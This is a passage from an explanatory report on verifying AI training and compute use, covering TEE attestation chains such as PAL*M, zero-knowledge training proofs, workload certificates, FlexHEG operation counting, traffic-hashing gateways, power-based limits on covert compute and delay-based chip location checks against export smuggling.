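If the training runs inside a TEE, the verifier does not have to reconstruct it from checkpoints. Laminator took this approach for small classifiers in an SGX enclave. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) extends it to language models, using an Intel TDX confidential virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. A request goes through six steps.

1. An initiator, for example the developer or a customer, names an operation and supplies a challenge and the inputs. The host stores the inputs on its disk, which the CVM does not trust.
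2. PAL\*M's software in the CVM reads the inputs and measures them.
3. The CVM and the GPU carry out the operation, and the CVM obtains the GPU's attestation.
4. The CVM measures the outputs.
5. The CVM puts the name of the operation, the challenge and the measurements in report data and requests a TDX quote.
6. The initiator passes the quote to the verifier, who checks the signature, the CVM's software, the GPU's evidence and the digests. A trusted authority supplies the expected values.

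The binding is

report data = (operation, challenge, input digests, output digests)

The software presumably hashes this list to fit it into the field. The verifier takes no part in the run, so the challenge normally comes from a timestamp rather than from a nonce that the verifier chooses. Any number of verifiers can then use the same quote.

For pretraining, the input digests cover the model's architecture, the settings, the tokenizer and the dataset, and the output digest covers the trained model. The CVM's measurement identifies the code, and the two hardware attestations identify the kind of machine. The input digests do not cover the starting weights, so the verifier relies on the measured program to create them as the settings prescribe. For fine-tuning, the starting model is an input with its own digest.

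As with Laminator, the developer can keep the data and the model private, but someone the verifier trusts has to vouch for the dataset that a digest represents. PAL\*M can help by attesting statistics about a dataset, such as the distribution of word lengths.

### Why an ordinary hash fails

If a dataset fits in the CVM's memory, the software can hash it once while loading it, as Laminator does. Training datasets are often too large for this. The Pile, a text dataset, takes up more than 800 gigabytes, while the CVM in the experiments had 128 gigabytes of memory. The training program therefore leaves the data on the host's disk and fetches each record when it needs it.

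To prevent anyone from substituting data after it has been measured, the software has to hash each record as it arrives. But training programs usually read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash depends on that order. Two honest runs on the same data would give different digests, and neither would match a published reference value.

PAL\*M uses an incremental multiset hash, which turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers together. The product is the same in any order:

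MSH = h(d₁ ∥ 1) × h(d₂ ∥ 2) × … × h(dₙ ∥ n) mod q

The function h maps a record and its index to a number, and "mod q" means taking the remainder after division by a large prime q. The software needs to store only the current product.

In a toy example, q = 101 and there are three records, "cat", "dog" and "owl". Hashing each record with its index gives 7, 12 and 30. The table shows the running product as the program reads the records.

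| What the program receives | After one record | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records 1, 2, 3 | 7 | 84 | 96 |
| Records 3, 1, 2 | 30 | 8 | 96 |
| Records 1, 2, 3, with "dog" changed to "fox" (hash 13) | 7 | 91 | 3 |
| "dog" when it asks for record 1, "cat" when it asks for record 2 (hashes 45 and 9), then record 3 | 45 | 1 | 30 |

Both honest orders end at 96. The altered record changes the result, and so does the swap, even though the program still received the right three words. Without the indices, the check would miss the swap, and a host could use it to influence the model, since the order of training data can affect properties such as fairness. With a prime as small as 101, wrong data would often give the right result by chance. PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime.

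The final product does not show which order the program chose. The order depends on the measured code and the settings, whereas Choi and colleagues' seed fixes it explicitly. The method also requires the program to read every record exactly once. For programs that use only part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, which takes longer per record but can confirm each record separately.

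### Joining the steps into a chain

A finished language model results from several operations, often run months apart and on different machines. Each PAL\*M attestation covers one operation. A verifier can connect two attestations when the output digest of one is an input digest of the other. In the hypothetical example below, letters stand for digests.

| Operation | Main input digests | Output digest |
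|---|---|---|
| Preparing the pretraining data | Raw text A | Prepared text B |
| Pretraining | Prepared text B, settings, architecture, tokenizer | Model C |
| Preparing the fine-tuning data | Raw examples D | Prepared examples E |
| Fine-tuning | Model C, prepared examples E, settings, tokenizer | Model F |
| Quantisation | Model F, settings, tokenizer | Model G |

A verifier that finds model G in service can trace it back to model F, model C and the two raw datasets. If the developer had secretly trained model F a little more before quantising it, the input digest in the quantisation record would not match the digest recorded for model F. The chain would stop there, and the verifier would know that part of the history was missing. An attested safety test or answer can be added to the end of the chain in the same way.

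The evidence in this chain can safely come from several machines, because identical digests mean identical files wherever the machines are. Normally, evidence from several machines is a warning sign of splicing. The verifier still has to check every quote in the chain, including the CVM's software and the GPU's evidence, because a single false quote signed with a stolen key could give a model a false training history.

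The digests must also be of the same kind. If one operation records an ordinary hash of a dataset and the next records a multiset hash, the values will not match even though the data are the same. PAL\*M therefore has an operation that reads a dataset, computes both hashes and attests that they come from the same data. This took 337.5 seconds for a hundredth of BookCorpus, a collection of novels. The whole collection would take more than nine hours at that rate, but the developer would need to run the operation only once.

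### Overhead and model sizes

Chantasantitam and colleagues pretrained only GPT-2 (124 million parameters). They fine-tuned Phi-4-Mini (3.8 billion), Gemma 3 (4 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights while the original weights stay fixed. They also quantised the Llama model.

PAL\*M reports an overhead of less than 11 percent for common operations, which is slightly too favourable. The percentage is the extra time divided by a total that already includes it, and even by that measure MMLU and a chat session with Llama reached 11.2 and 11.4 percent. The table compares running times with and without PAL\*M, with any dataset stored on the host's disk.

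| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing a hundredth of BookCorpus | 236.1 s | 378.6 s | 60% |
| Pretraining GPT-2 | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Quantising Llama | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 5.1% |
| Testing Llama on MMLU | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 13% |
| Llama chat session with 50 questions | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 13% |
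| Single answer from Llama | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

Measuring a record takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds regardless of the operation, which adds little to the time of a training step but a lot to that of simple data processing. Another multiset hash, based on elliptic curves, cut the measurement overhead by almost half in one test. For a single answer, most of the extra time went into hashing the 15-gigabyte model. All the comparison runs also took place inside a CVM, so the figures exclude the overhead of confidential computing itself.

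The larger obstacle is that developers train their biggest models on thousands of accelerators at once. The PAL\*M prototype used one GPU, and the design assumes that the model fits in its memory. With more machines, each could attest its share of the data, and multiplying the multiset hashes of the shares would give a hash of the whole dataset. But the machines also exchange gradients throughout the run, so one corrupted machine could influence the shared model. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave distributed training to future work, so PAL\*M cannot yet attest the pretraining of a frontier model.

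### What the formal proof covers

Chantasantitam and colleagues modelled the protocol in Tamarin. They considered four cases, with the dataset in memory or on disk and the outputs public or private. Under their assumptions, the analysis established that:

- the signing keys and private outputs stay secret
- an accepted quote describes a CVM image that the host really installed
- the genuine quoting software signed the quote after checking that nobody had altered the underlying report
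- the inputs in the quote are the ones the CVM loaded
- the output came from the stated operation on those inputs

The formal model represents training as an abstract function, so the proof cannot show that the training code actually performs training. The model also covers only reading the records on disk in numerical order. A handwritten proof covers other orders by showing that a host could supply wrong records undetected only by finding a collision in the multiset hash.

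The analysis treats the CVM and its GPU as a single trusted unit and does not model the reassignment of a GPU. It excludes side channels, denial of service and physical attacks, including swapping GPUs and tapping the memory bus. The proof therefore does not cover a developer that physically extracts an attestation key in its own data centre. In their later EVOLVE paper, Chantasantitam and colleagues add that PAL\*M attests the CVM's initial software and would not detect an attack on that software while it runs.

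### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. The prover first publishes commitments, short values that fix the data and weights without disclosing them. The prover then proves that a declared training algorithm, run on the committed data, produced the committed final weights. The chance of anyone producing a valid proof of a false statement is negligible, so the proof for one model cannot pass as the history of another. This guarantee does not depend on a secret hardware key or a guarded building.

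Proving training this way takes an enormous amount of computation because the prover has to turn every step into equations, including calculating the gradients and updating the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls training "substantially harder" to prove than the use of a finished model, because it is longer, often random, and each step depends on the last. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compiles the computational overhead of four earlier systems: zkPoT, Confidential-DPproof, ZKAudit and Kaizen.

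| System | Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 600 s | 30 s |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2 (images) | 3.5 million | 328 s per step | 6 ms |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 (images) | 10.1 million | 882 s per step | 130 ms |

Liang and colleagues reran only zkPoT and took the other figures from the original papers, so the hardware differs. At Kaizen's rate, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take six months, and GPT-2 is 12 times as large as the model Kaizen was tested on. Proving times vary widely between systems. Liu and Sharma cite one, zkDL, that proves an update of a 10-million-parameter network in less than a second, but they still consider such methods usually too slow. The title of a June 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen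 and Wang, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, suggests a more hopeful view.

Fine-tuning is a more realistic target, since methods such as LoRA change only a small set of weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds of proving time per step with a small adapter and 31.2 seconds with one twice as large. Ten thousand steps with the small adapter would take about two days to prove. A laptop could check the final proof in 181 milliseconds. Such a proof could replace the fine-tuning link in a chain of attestations, but the original model's history would need separate evidence.

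The zkLLMPoT proof shows how a finished model performs on test text, although its name suggests a proof of training. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the text, so the developer cannot tune the model to the test. Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times are sums of separate benchmarks for the main operations, using synthetic inputs. Liang and colleagues state that the proof leaves out the training steps, so a regulator that accepted it as evidence of which data the developer had used would be making the same mistake as one that accepted a transplanted attestation.

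## Linking usage records to the chips that did the work

A chain of training attestations can account for every step behind one model, yet the developer may have trained another model that no attestation covers. Enforcing rules on large training runs therefore also requires a full account of which chips ran, for how long and on what workloads. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, notes that a limit can apply to total computation or to processing speed. Checking a limit on speed mainly requires knowing what hardware is available at a given moment, while checking a limit on total computation requires usage records for the whole period.

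Cloud companies already keep such records for billing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they report each customer's total twice a year to the US agency in charge of export controls or to accredited auditors, using the formula

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent utilisation for 30 days, perform about 1.04 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU AI Act's threshold. The provider compares the sum of all jobs with the accelerator-hours it billed. This catches mistakes, but a dishonest provider controls both sets of figures.

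Each set of billing records also covers only one company. Ansari notes that the records miss computers that developers own, and customers who spread their work over several providers. According to an analysis Ansari cites, training the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could in theory appear as 58 separate jobs of 10^22, so nobody would see the total even though every record was accurate.

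### True records that give a false total

A usage record is transplanted when a verifier counts it toward the wrong chip, job or period. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 chips for 100 hours, for a total of 100,000 chip-hours. The operator's genuine records cover 85,000, so a verifier would ask about the other 15,000. If the verifier mistakes a second copy of a 15,000-chip-hour record for a separate job, the records add up to 100,000 and the verifier has no reason to ask. Listing the chips and times in each record prevents this, because the same chip-hours cannot have gone to two jobs.

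*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes other ways to inflate an account of innocent work, such as declaring computations that the chips never performed. The paper suggests looking for near-duplicate jobs, searching the declared code for steps with no effect, and requiring intermediate results that a verifier can reproduce. Baker and colleagues expect searching for steps with no effect to be the hardest of the three.

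A signature can prove that a record is authentic, but not that no other record exists. Baker and colleagues therefore separate the accuracy of declared work from its completeness, meaning that known clusters did no undeclared work. Hidden clusters are a further problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a data centre could argue for completeness. The data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets a verifier confirm the entries, and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. This method, called compute accounting, works only if the verifier knows how many chips there are.

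### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues propose that chips produce the records themselves. Their workload certificates depend on secure boot, a feature that prevents a chip from running unapproved system software (firmware and operating system). The approved software has a signing key that the chip's owner cannot read.

1. **Declaration.** The operator loads a job and labels it as training or inference. The label also identifies the parts of memory or network traffic that will hold the weights and the data.
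2. **Logging.** The system software records what the job does, and may compare it with the declaration straight away.
3. **Signature.** The software signs a certificate that links the result to the code, model and data. The CPU that coordinates the job can add the identities of all the chips in the cluster.
4. **Later checking.** The verifier tests the logged data inside a TEE or on a separate cluster that both sides have secured.

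The comparison with the declaration is difficult because an operator could encode a model's weights in harmless-looking output, so the software cannot rely on the cluster's final output to identify the trained model. It has to look for signs of training in the code and in the movement of data, such as the repeated pooling of results between chips that train a model together. Baker and colleagues list reliably identifying disguised weights and data as an unsolved problem.

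The list of chip identities guards against clusters in which only some chips keep logs. Without the list, a verifier could accept a genuine certificate as an account of the whole job when unlogged chips had done much of the work. Each compliant chip could also require proof that its neighbours run the approved software, then encrypt its connections to them so that nobody can replace a neighbour later. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise proposes encrypted connections to establish which components took part in a training run.

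To reveal missing certificates, Baker and colleagues offer four methods, which a verifier could combine.

| Method | How a missing certificate comes to light | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Secure storage | The chip counts its certificates and signs the count together with the verifier's nonce | The owner cannot reset the count |
| Secure memory | The chip keeps its certificates in memory and proves that it has not restarted | The chip has continuous power |
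| Compute accounting | The chip-hours on the certificates fall short of the known total | The verifier knows how many chips ran and for how long |
| Offline licensing | The chip loses some functions unless it receives confirmation that its certificates arrived | The owner cannot bypass the licence |

A limited open-source version of workload certificates exists, according to Baker and colleagues. The comprehensive version, which would protect against missing records, is still an outline.

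### Counting operations with FlexHEG

Workload certificates rely on security features inside the AI chip. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would move supervision to a second chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that contains the AI chip and a "guarantee processor", ideally with an open-source design. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip pass through this processor, which can also encrypt and sign them.

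*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how these processors could count the operations used to train a model on many chips. It assumes that each processor can meter its own AI chip, for example from the chip's performance counters, instructions or power use. Adding up the counts is harder, because results travel back and forth between chips.

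In their example, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000. The processors therefore keep a separate entry for each chip and never add two counts for the same one:

entry for a chip = the larger of the stored count and the received count

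total = sum of all entries

| Event | Single running total | Separate entries |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| B receives A's result and performs 1,000 | 3,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | 5,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000; total 3,000 |

Before a job, each AI chip restarts with its memory erased, and its guarantee processor creates a new session identifier with a count of zero. Every transmission between chips begins with the sender's full log. When a model leaves the system, it carries a signed certificate with the log, so anyone who later combines two files can see which sessions they share and count those only once. A log covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange.

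The method binds the total to a particular output. The total is an upper limit because it includes every logged operation that could have influenced that output. It leaves out work whose results a chip never passed on, such as failed attempts at generating training data, so a low count for one exported model is no evidence that the data centre did nothing else.

Someone could also take a model out of the system and later bring it back as ordinary input, without its history. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering" (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). The processors they propose would log a hash of all outside data, and an auditor would have to vouch for the data's origin or confirm that the data was at least a few months old. With a cap of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month wait between runs, reaching 10^27 in ten consecutive runs would take more than two years.

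### Hashing a cluster's traffic

Both designs require the operator and the verifier to trust the same processor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., June 2026) proposes a design meant to avoid this. It places a gateway on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. The verifier receives hashes of the traffic, while the operator keeps the traffic itself.

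1. The data centre decrypts incoming traffic and passes it through the gateway. Outgoing traffic takes the same route in reverse.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message. Where it needs random values, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.
3. The gateway releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could also carry a message.
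4. A processor hashes the packets' contents in groups and sends the hashes to the verifier over a separate optical fibre.
5. The operator stores the original data and notes which prompts and answers belong to each hash.
6. The verifier later picks hashes at random. The operator sends the matching records to a verification facility, which recomputes the answers and compares the hashes.

The operator and the verifier each supply some of the components and can watch the other's. An optical splitter, a passive device that divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that the hashes are correct and that nothing else is leaving. The verifier uses its own splitter to check that the operator has not altered the hashes on the way.

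Recomputation prevents a transplant because a record from a different job would produce a different hash. As with SciCheck's training segments, the verifier needs to check only a random sample. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 checks give the verifier a 96 percent chance of detecting at least one, however much traffic the cluster handles.

Group size is a trade-off between storage and recomputation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage for a cluster of 100,000 NVIDIA Hopper GPUs that sends each token in its own packet. The other two rows below are derived from their figure for one packet per hash.

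| Packets per hash | Hashes per year | What the facility must reproduce for one check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 petabytes | One packet |
| 150 | 1.3 petabytes | 150 packets, possibly from several answers |
| A month's traffic | 12 hashes, less than 400 bytes | A month of work |

If each hash covers 150 one-token packets and two answers have 120 and 70 tokens, the first hash covers all of the 120-token answer and the first 30 tokens of the other, so the facility needs both prompts to reproduce it. Hashing very few packets together would threaten confidentiality. If a hash covered a single token and nothing unpredictable, the verifier could identify the token by hashing every token in the model's vocabulary. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing about 100 packets together.

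The operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of original data a year. At early 2026 prices, the hard drives would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of a data centre of this size. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because compression and more efficient packaging would reduce the volume considerably.

Cankaya and colleagues have so far run only a software simulation, at about 39 megabits per second. A single link at the edge of a data centre is commonly more than 2,500 times as fast. Other groups have built devices that clean up packet headers at such speeds, and stock exchanges use similar hardware to record trades, but nobody has assembled and tested the full gateway. The researchers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

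Slight differences between runs leave a larger gap, because the facility has to tolerate small deviations in the recomputed answers and an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly reproducible inference would largely close the gap. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software for it, reportedly with little loss of speed.

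The claim that the design needs no mutually trusted processor applies to the gateway, not to the verification facility. In one solution from Baker and colleagues' paper, the verifier supplies and secures the facility's computers while the operator controls what information leaves the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted infrastructure for re-running work "a tall order". Cankaya and colleagues suggest surrounding untrusted computers with similar gateways, or imitating the operator's chips in software.

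### Measuring what the records leave out

The gateway monitors results leaving the cluster but not the computation inside it. Cankaya and colleagues argue that, after enough successful checks, the verifier can conclude that the cluster had no spare time for hidden work. This follows only if the declared work used nearly all of the cluster's capacity, so the verifier also needs an independent measurement of total use.

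Power meters are an obvious candidate because every operation takes energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter would fail to exclude. They express it as a fraction β of the machine's capacity, which is the smaller of two limits:

energy limit = h(r₂ − r₁)/r₀ + E/(r₀C)

time limit = γ(1 − h)

Here h is the share of capacity that declared work uses, and C is the capacity over the whole period. A declared operation can use from r₁ to r₂ in energy, and r₀ is the least energy a hidden operation could need. E is the uncertainty in the energy for cooling, idling and other overheads. Hidden work can run γ times as fast as declared work if it uses a less precise number format, so β can exceed 1.

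On NVIDIA A100 GPUs, β was 1.16 in the worst case, so the meter alone could not rule out hidden work exceeding the machine's entire capacity in the declared format. This bound is conservative, but the researchers also found a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of that capacity. With the strictest additional conditions, including the right to re-run declared work under the same operating conditions, β fell to 0.059.

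If the lowest figure also held for 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example, the unexplained capacity over 30 days would still be about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, more than the EU threshold. The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place. A power meter therefore cannot replace authentic records, although it can limit what they omit.

Measurements can also show what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), an external sensor recorded the current that one H200 GPU drew over 23.4 hours. A detector that had learned only from permitted work (inference and idling) caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference tasks. Its median delay was three seconds, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The test used a small model with 168 million parameters and did not include an operator who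 adapts to the detector.

The detector's reference recordings can misrepresent permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the detector raised false alarms almost constantly while the GPU was idle, so a verifier would notice the mistake. But if recordings of permitted work secretly included training, the detector could miss hidden training without raising any false alarms. The verifier must therefore control what the chip does during these recordings.

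### Whose hardware to trust

Baker and colleagues see advantages in building on chip makers' keys. AI chips already contain keys for attestation, and security features inside a chip have direct access to its code and data, while outside devices have to infer them. In the long run, this access could leave the smallest margin of error. A national regulator might accept relying on the chip maker's keys, since it often has legal power over the developer and little reason to suspect the chip maker.

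A rival state may distrust the company that designs the chip, or that company's government. The company normally also approves the chip's firmware and certifies its keys, so the state has to consider that the company could approve false records or build in a backdoor. Accidental flaws are also common. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technology. Some hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

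States could try to establish joint trust in a chip by transferring the right to approve firmware to the verifier, then taking sample chips apart layer by layer and comparing them with the published design. Cankaya and colleagues are sceptical, citing a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others that found no single technique sufficient against a highly capable adversary. They prefer a gateway that does not need a jointly trusted chip.

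FlexHEG is a compromise between these positions. It still relies on keys in hardware, but outsiders could audit the guarantee processor's open-source design, and an update could require approval from an agreed number of governments. Both sides would still have to confirm that the manufactured processor matched the design.

The gateway replaces trust in chips with trust in the building. Cankaya and colleagues assume that no other channel leads out of the data centre, so inspectors would have to rule out hidden cables, radio signals and messages sent over the power lines. Governments have more experience inspecting buildings than auditing chips, so the gateway is a more plausible starting point for rivals. Records signed with a chip maker's keys would still be useful as separate evidence, provided the agreement did not depend on them alone.

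### Readiness and tamper evidence

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rates 20 hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The table compares the ratings most relevant to usage records with what people have built or tested.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud usage and billing records | Currently deployable | Routine commercial systems |
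| Classifying workloads | Currently deployable if operators cooperate; near-term if they resist | Tests on single GPUs and in cooperative clusters |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work | Ordinary meters and laboratory tests |
| Attesting workloads in TEEs | Requires research and development | Commercial TEEs and limited workload certificates |
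| On-chip metering | Requires research and development | Performance counters made for debugging |
| FlexHEG records | Requires research and development | Designs |
| Hashing a cluster's traffic | Not rated | A software simulation |

The ratings are based on Ansari's own reading of the literature, not on tests or a panel of experts. Ansari found no systematic tests of workload classifiers against deliberate evasion, but Kimpson summarises two newer studies, from 2026, that did such tests. Accuracy was 97 to 98 percent on ordinary workloads, but detection fell to 43 percent against one form of disguise.

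Ansari compares three designs for on-chip metering. The cheapest reuses the performance counters already in AI chips, but software can access them too easily for them to be trusted when the owner is dishonest. The second spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, which provides redundancy but exposes every block to physical attack. The third, FlexHEG, puts the protection in a single enclosure, which is easier to harden but creates a single point of failure. Ansari favours adapted counters for cooperative providers in the near term and enclosed processors for international agreements. Development could take 18 months to four years, and it could take another four years before enough chips had the feature.

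Ansari also argues that such hardware need not be tamper-proof. For companies and non-state groups, cheating only has to cost more than complying. States have laboratories that can open and alter individual chips, but doing this to thousands would be too expensive even for them. It is therefore enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find later, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals and accounts.

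Sampling supports this argument. If someone has altered 1 percent of a large number of chips, inspecting 299 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them, assuming inspectors recognise the damage. A sample that size would probably miss a single altered chip among 100,000, but one chip hardly affects the total.

Stolen keys weaken the argument, because copying a key takes almost no effort. An attacker who extracts the key from one chip, as researchers did with server processors in 2025, can sign any number of false records without touching another chip. The chip identities in workload certificates limit the damage, since a verifier that checks them will never count more than one chip's hours for each key. Tamper evidence is therefore an adequate standard only if each record is also bound to a chip.

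Sabotage before delivery is harder to deal with because a chip backdoored at the factory still has intact seals. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states and suggests examining cross-sections of chips, but inspectors would need a design they trust for comparison, which raises the dispute over chip makers again.

Tamper evidence also does not stop a state that is willing to be caught. Petrie and Aarne accept it for verifying past work, but to enforce rules on future work they want an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. Otherwise, inspectors must visit often enough to find the damage before the training run ends. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example pass the EU threshold in 30 days, so an annual inspection could find the broken seals eleven months too late.

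## Linking a chip's identity to its location

A usage record can identify the chips that did a job without showing which country they are in, which regulators need to know to enforce export controls. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers buy them through shell companies in other countries and ship them to China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate of 100,000 smuggled GPUs in 2024, within a range of tens of thousands to one million. In this setting, a transplanted attestation is one that a regulator accepts as proof that a chip is in Malaysia, for example, when it is in China.

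GPS is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, but its signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre. They are also easy to fake with about $200 of equipment, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Positioning based on nearby phone masts or Wi-Fi routers has a similar record of manipulation, and the chip would need an antenna. IAPS therefore favours measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message.

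### How delay limits distance

A delay-based check has three steps.

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a nonce.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and returns the signature.
3. The server notes the round-trip time and checks the signature against the chip's certificate.

Since the signal has to travel to the chip and back, the time limits how far away the signer can be:

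distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Light in a glass fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200,000 kilometres per second. For a round trip of 20 milliseconds, the calculation is

½ × 0.020 s × 200,000 km/s = 2,000 km

The signer is therefore inside a circle with a radius of 2,000 kilometres around the server. If several servers are used, the signer must be where all their circles overlap. Radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light, so a verifier that cannot rule out a radio link should allow for a radius of 3,000 kilometres.

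Signals on real networks take detours and wait in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. Every extra millisecond of delay adds 100 kilometres to the radius. Slow signatures were one reason Parno rejected such checks for TPMs.

Some methods estimate position more precisely by comparing the delay with typical internet delays instead of the physical limit. IAPS warns that dark fibre, a private line without other traffic, could be faster than a typical connection and so make a chip look closer than it is. The formula above avoids this problem because it assumes a perfectly direct fibre.

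### Why a slow answer proves little

An operator can delay an answer but cannot make it travel faster than the physical limit, so added delay can only make the chip look farther away. Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore and a developer declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur. The times below are hypothetical.

| Where the signing key is | Round-trip time | Limit on distance | Could it be in China? |
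|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km away | 5 ms | 500 km | No |
| Kuala Lumpur, with 15 ms of added delay | 20 ms | 2,000 km | Yes, because the circle just reaches the island of Hainan |
| Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away | At least 26 ms | At least 2,600 km | Yes |

The server must be close to the chip's declared location. If that location is Kuala Lumpur, an honest operator there has every reason to answer quickly, and a dishonest one in Shenzhen cannot. Alpay and Alpay (2026) point out in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* that a slow answer is not evidence that a chip is outside a forbidden region. A server in Beijing could therefore never prove that a chip is somewhere else.

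A slow response can still be a reason to investigate. AI Frontiers notes that heavy delay would produce a suspiciously large range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe. IAPS also proposes that regulators investigate chips that stop responding or whose usual delay suddenly changes, although a change in the data centre's network connection could have the same effect.

### The check locates the key

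The round-trip time would reveal a relay from Singapore to a chip in Shenzhen, but the signature identifies only a key. If someone has extracted the key from the chip, as researchers did with server processors in 2025, a different device near the landmark server can use it to answer on time. The timing shows that the key is nearby, but the verifier wrongly concludes that the chip is too, because nothing confirms that the device using the key is the chip the manufacturer gave it to.

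James Petrie, a compute security specialist quoted by AI Frontiers, thinks the key would be hard to extract because it is very small and, according to NVIDIA's public documents, located on the chip itself. AI Frontiers adds that a determined attacker with highly specialised tools might still try.

### Demonstrations and precision

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration with NVIDIA H100 chips, which can already prove their identity with a signature. The landmark servers ran on Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, which suggests that a verifier could rent much of the network it needs. Transformer does not state how precise the demonstration was. IAPS estimates the precision of delay-based methods in general at about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method and conditions.

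Alpay and Alpay measured the delays to three rented GPU machines. For the two more precise tests, they used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices with published locations. They then checked whether the results would rule out a set of false locations around the world.

| Machine | Landmarks used | Tightest single limit | Result for the declared site | False locations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
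| Machine in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Consistent | 9 of the 10 listed |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km | 11 of 11 |
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km | 11 of 11 |

The difference comes mainly from how close the nearest landmark was. One device answered the B200's host after a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, so the host was at most 79 kilometres away from it. In the Sofia test, the circles were so large that Reykjavik was also a possible location. Alpay and Alpay ruled it out based on which company's network the machine was on. They also had to discard one landmark in the B200 test because its published location was wrong, and the measured delay was physically impossible for that location. A verifier that relies on landmarks run by volunteers therefore needs enough of them to expose an error.

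These tests timed the host computer's network connection and did not use a signature from the GPU. They show how well a network of landmarks can locate a machine, but not how much time a GPU's signature would add.

### Recognising the chip by its physical traits

An attacker with physical access to a GPU could extract its stored key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a paper presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Wayne Tee and Jonathan Happel therefore propose identifying GPUs by their hardware instead. A fingerprint is a set of measurements that differ between individual chips. The verifier records a chip's fingerprint once and later checks whether the chip that answers a location challenge matches it. Tee and Happel's proof of concept recognised GPUs with "up to 100%" accuracy in small-scale tests.

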